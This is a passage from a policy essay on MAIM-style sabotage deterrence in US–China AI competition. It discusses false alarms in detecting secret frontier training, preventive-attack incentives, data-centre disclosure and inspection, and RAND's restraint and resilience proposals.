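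False alarms are likely because frontier training is rare. Suppose that 5 of 500 computing centres do it, and that an agency's method recognises 90% of those sites but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The agency would flag about 54 centres, fewer than five of them correctly, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. China's idle centres make false alarms more likely, since an idle hall that suddenly fills up with customers looks much like one where a secret project has started.

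The pressure to act on such a warning would be strongest when time seemed short. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side wants to attack first because it fears the other is about to. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the same temptation as preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects the balance of power to turn against it.

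### Would disclosure or inspection help?

MAIM's supporters want rivals to see more of each other's work. They recommend talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, checks on where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Arnold notes that they also want data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Chinese companies have already moved to places such as Ulanqab, but they did so for cheap electricity.

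Disclosure can lower or raise the risk of attack, depending on what a state reveals. Evidence that a campus is serving chatbot users would prevent a false alarm and give an attacker little that it couldn't learn from satellite images. A full list of sites would raise the share that rivals could locate from under a tenth to perhaps nine-tenths, and the state would have to trust them not to use the list for targeting. Iran had let inspectors into the three plants that American forces later bombed, which may make other governments more reluctant to disclose their sites.

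The inspections would also have to be very thorough to rule out a hidden project. A missing 46,000 H100e would be under 2% of a total of 2.8 million, and smuggled chips alone may account for ten times that many. Inspectors would need records of what China's factories make and what it imports, as well as access to data halls. But a visit to one suspicious campus, or a shared record of what its chips did that month, could be enough to calm a particular fear.

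Hendrycks and Khoja admit that states won't quickly accept such measures without a strong reason, and expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. A developer could just as easily respond to the threat by hiding its chips. Its response probably depends on whether openness makes an attack less likely, and a government can't convincingly promise that it does while preparing to sabotage the sites it inspects.

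Some RAND researchers would rather reduce how much each side needs to know. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack based on a guess about what was running in a Chinese data hall. But such defences would take years to build, and nobody can test them against superintelligence until it exists.
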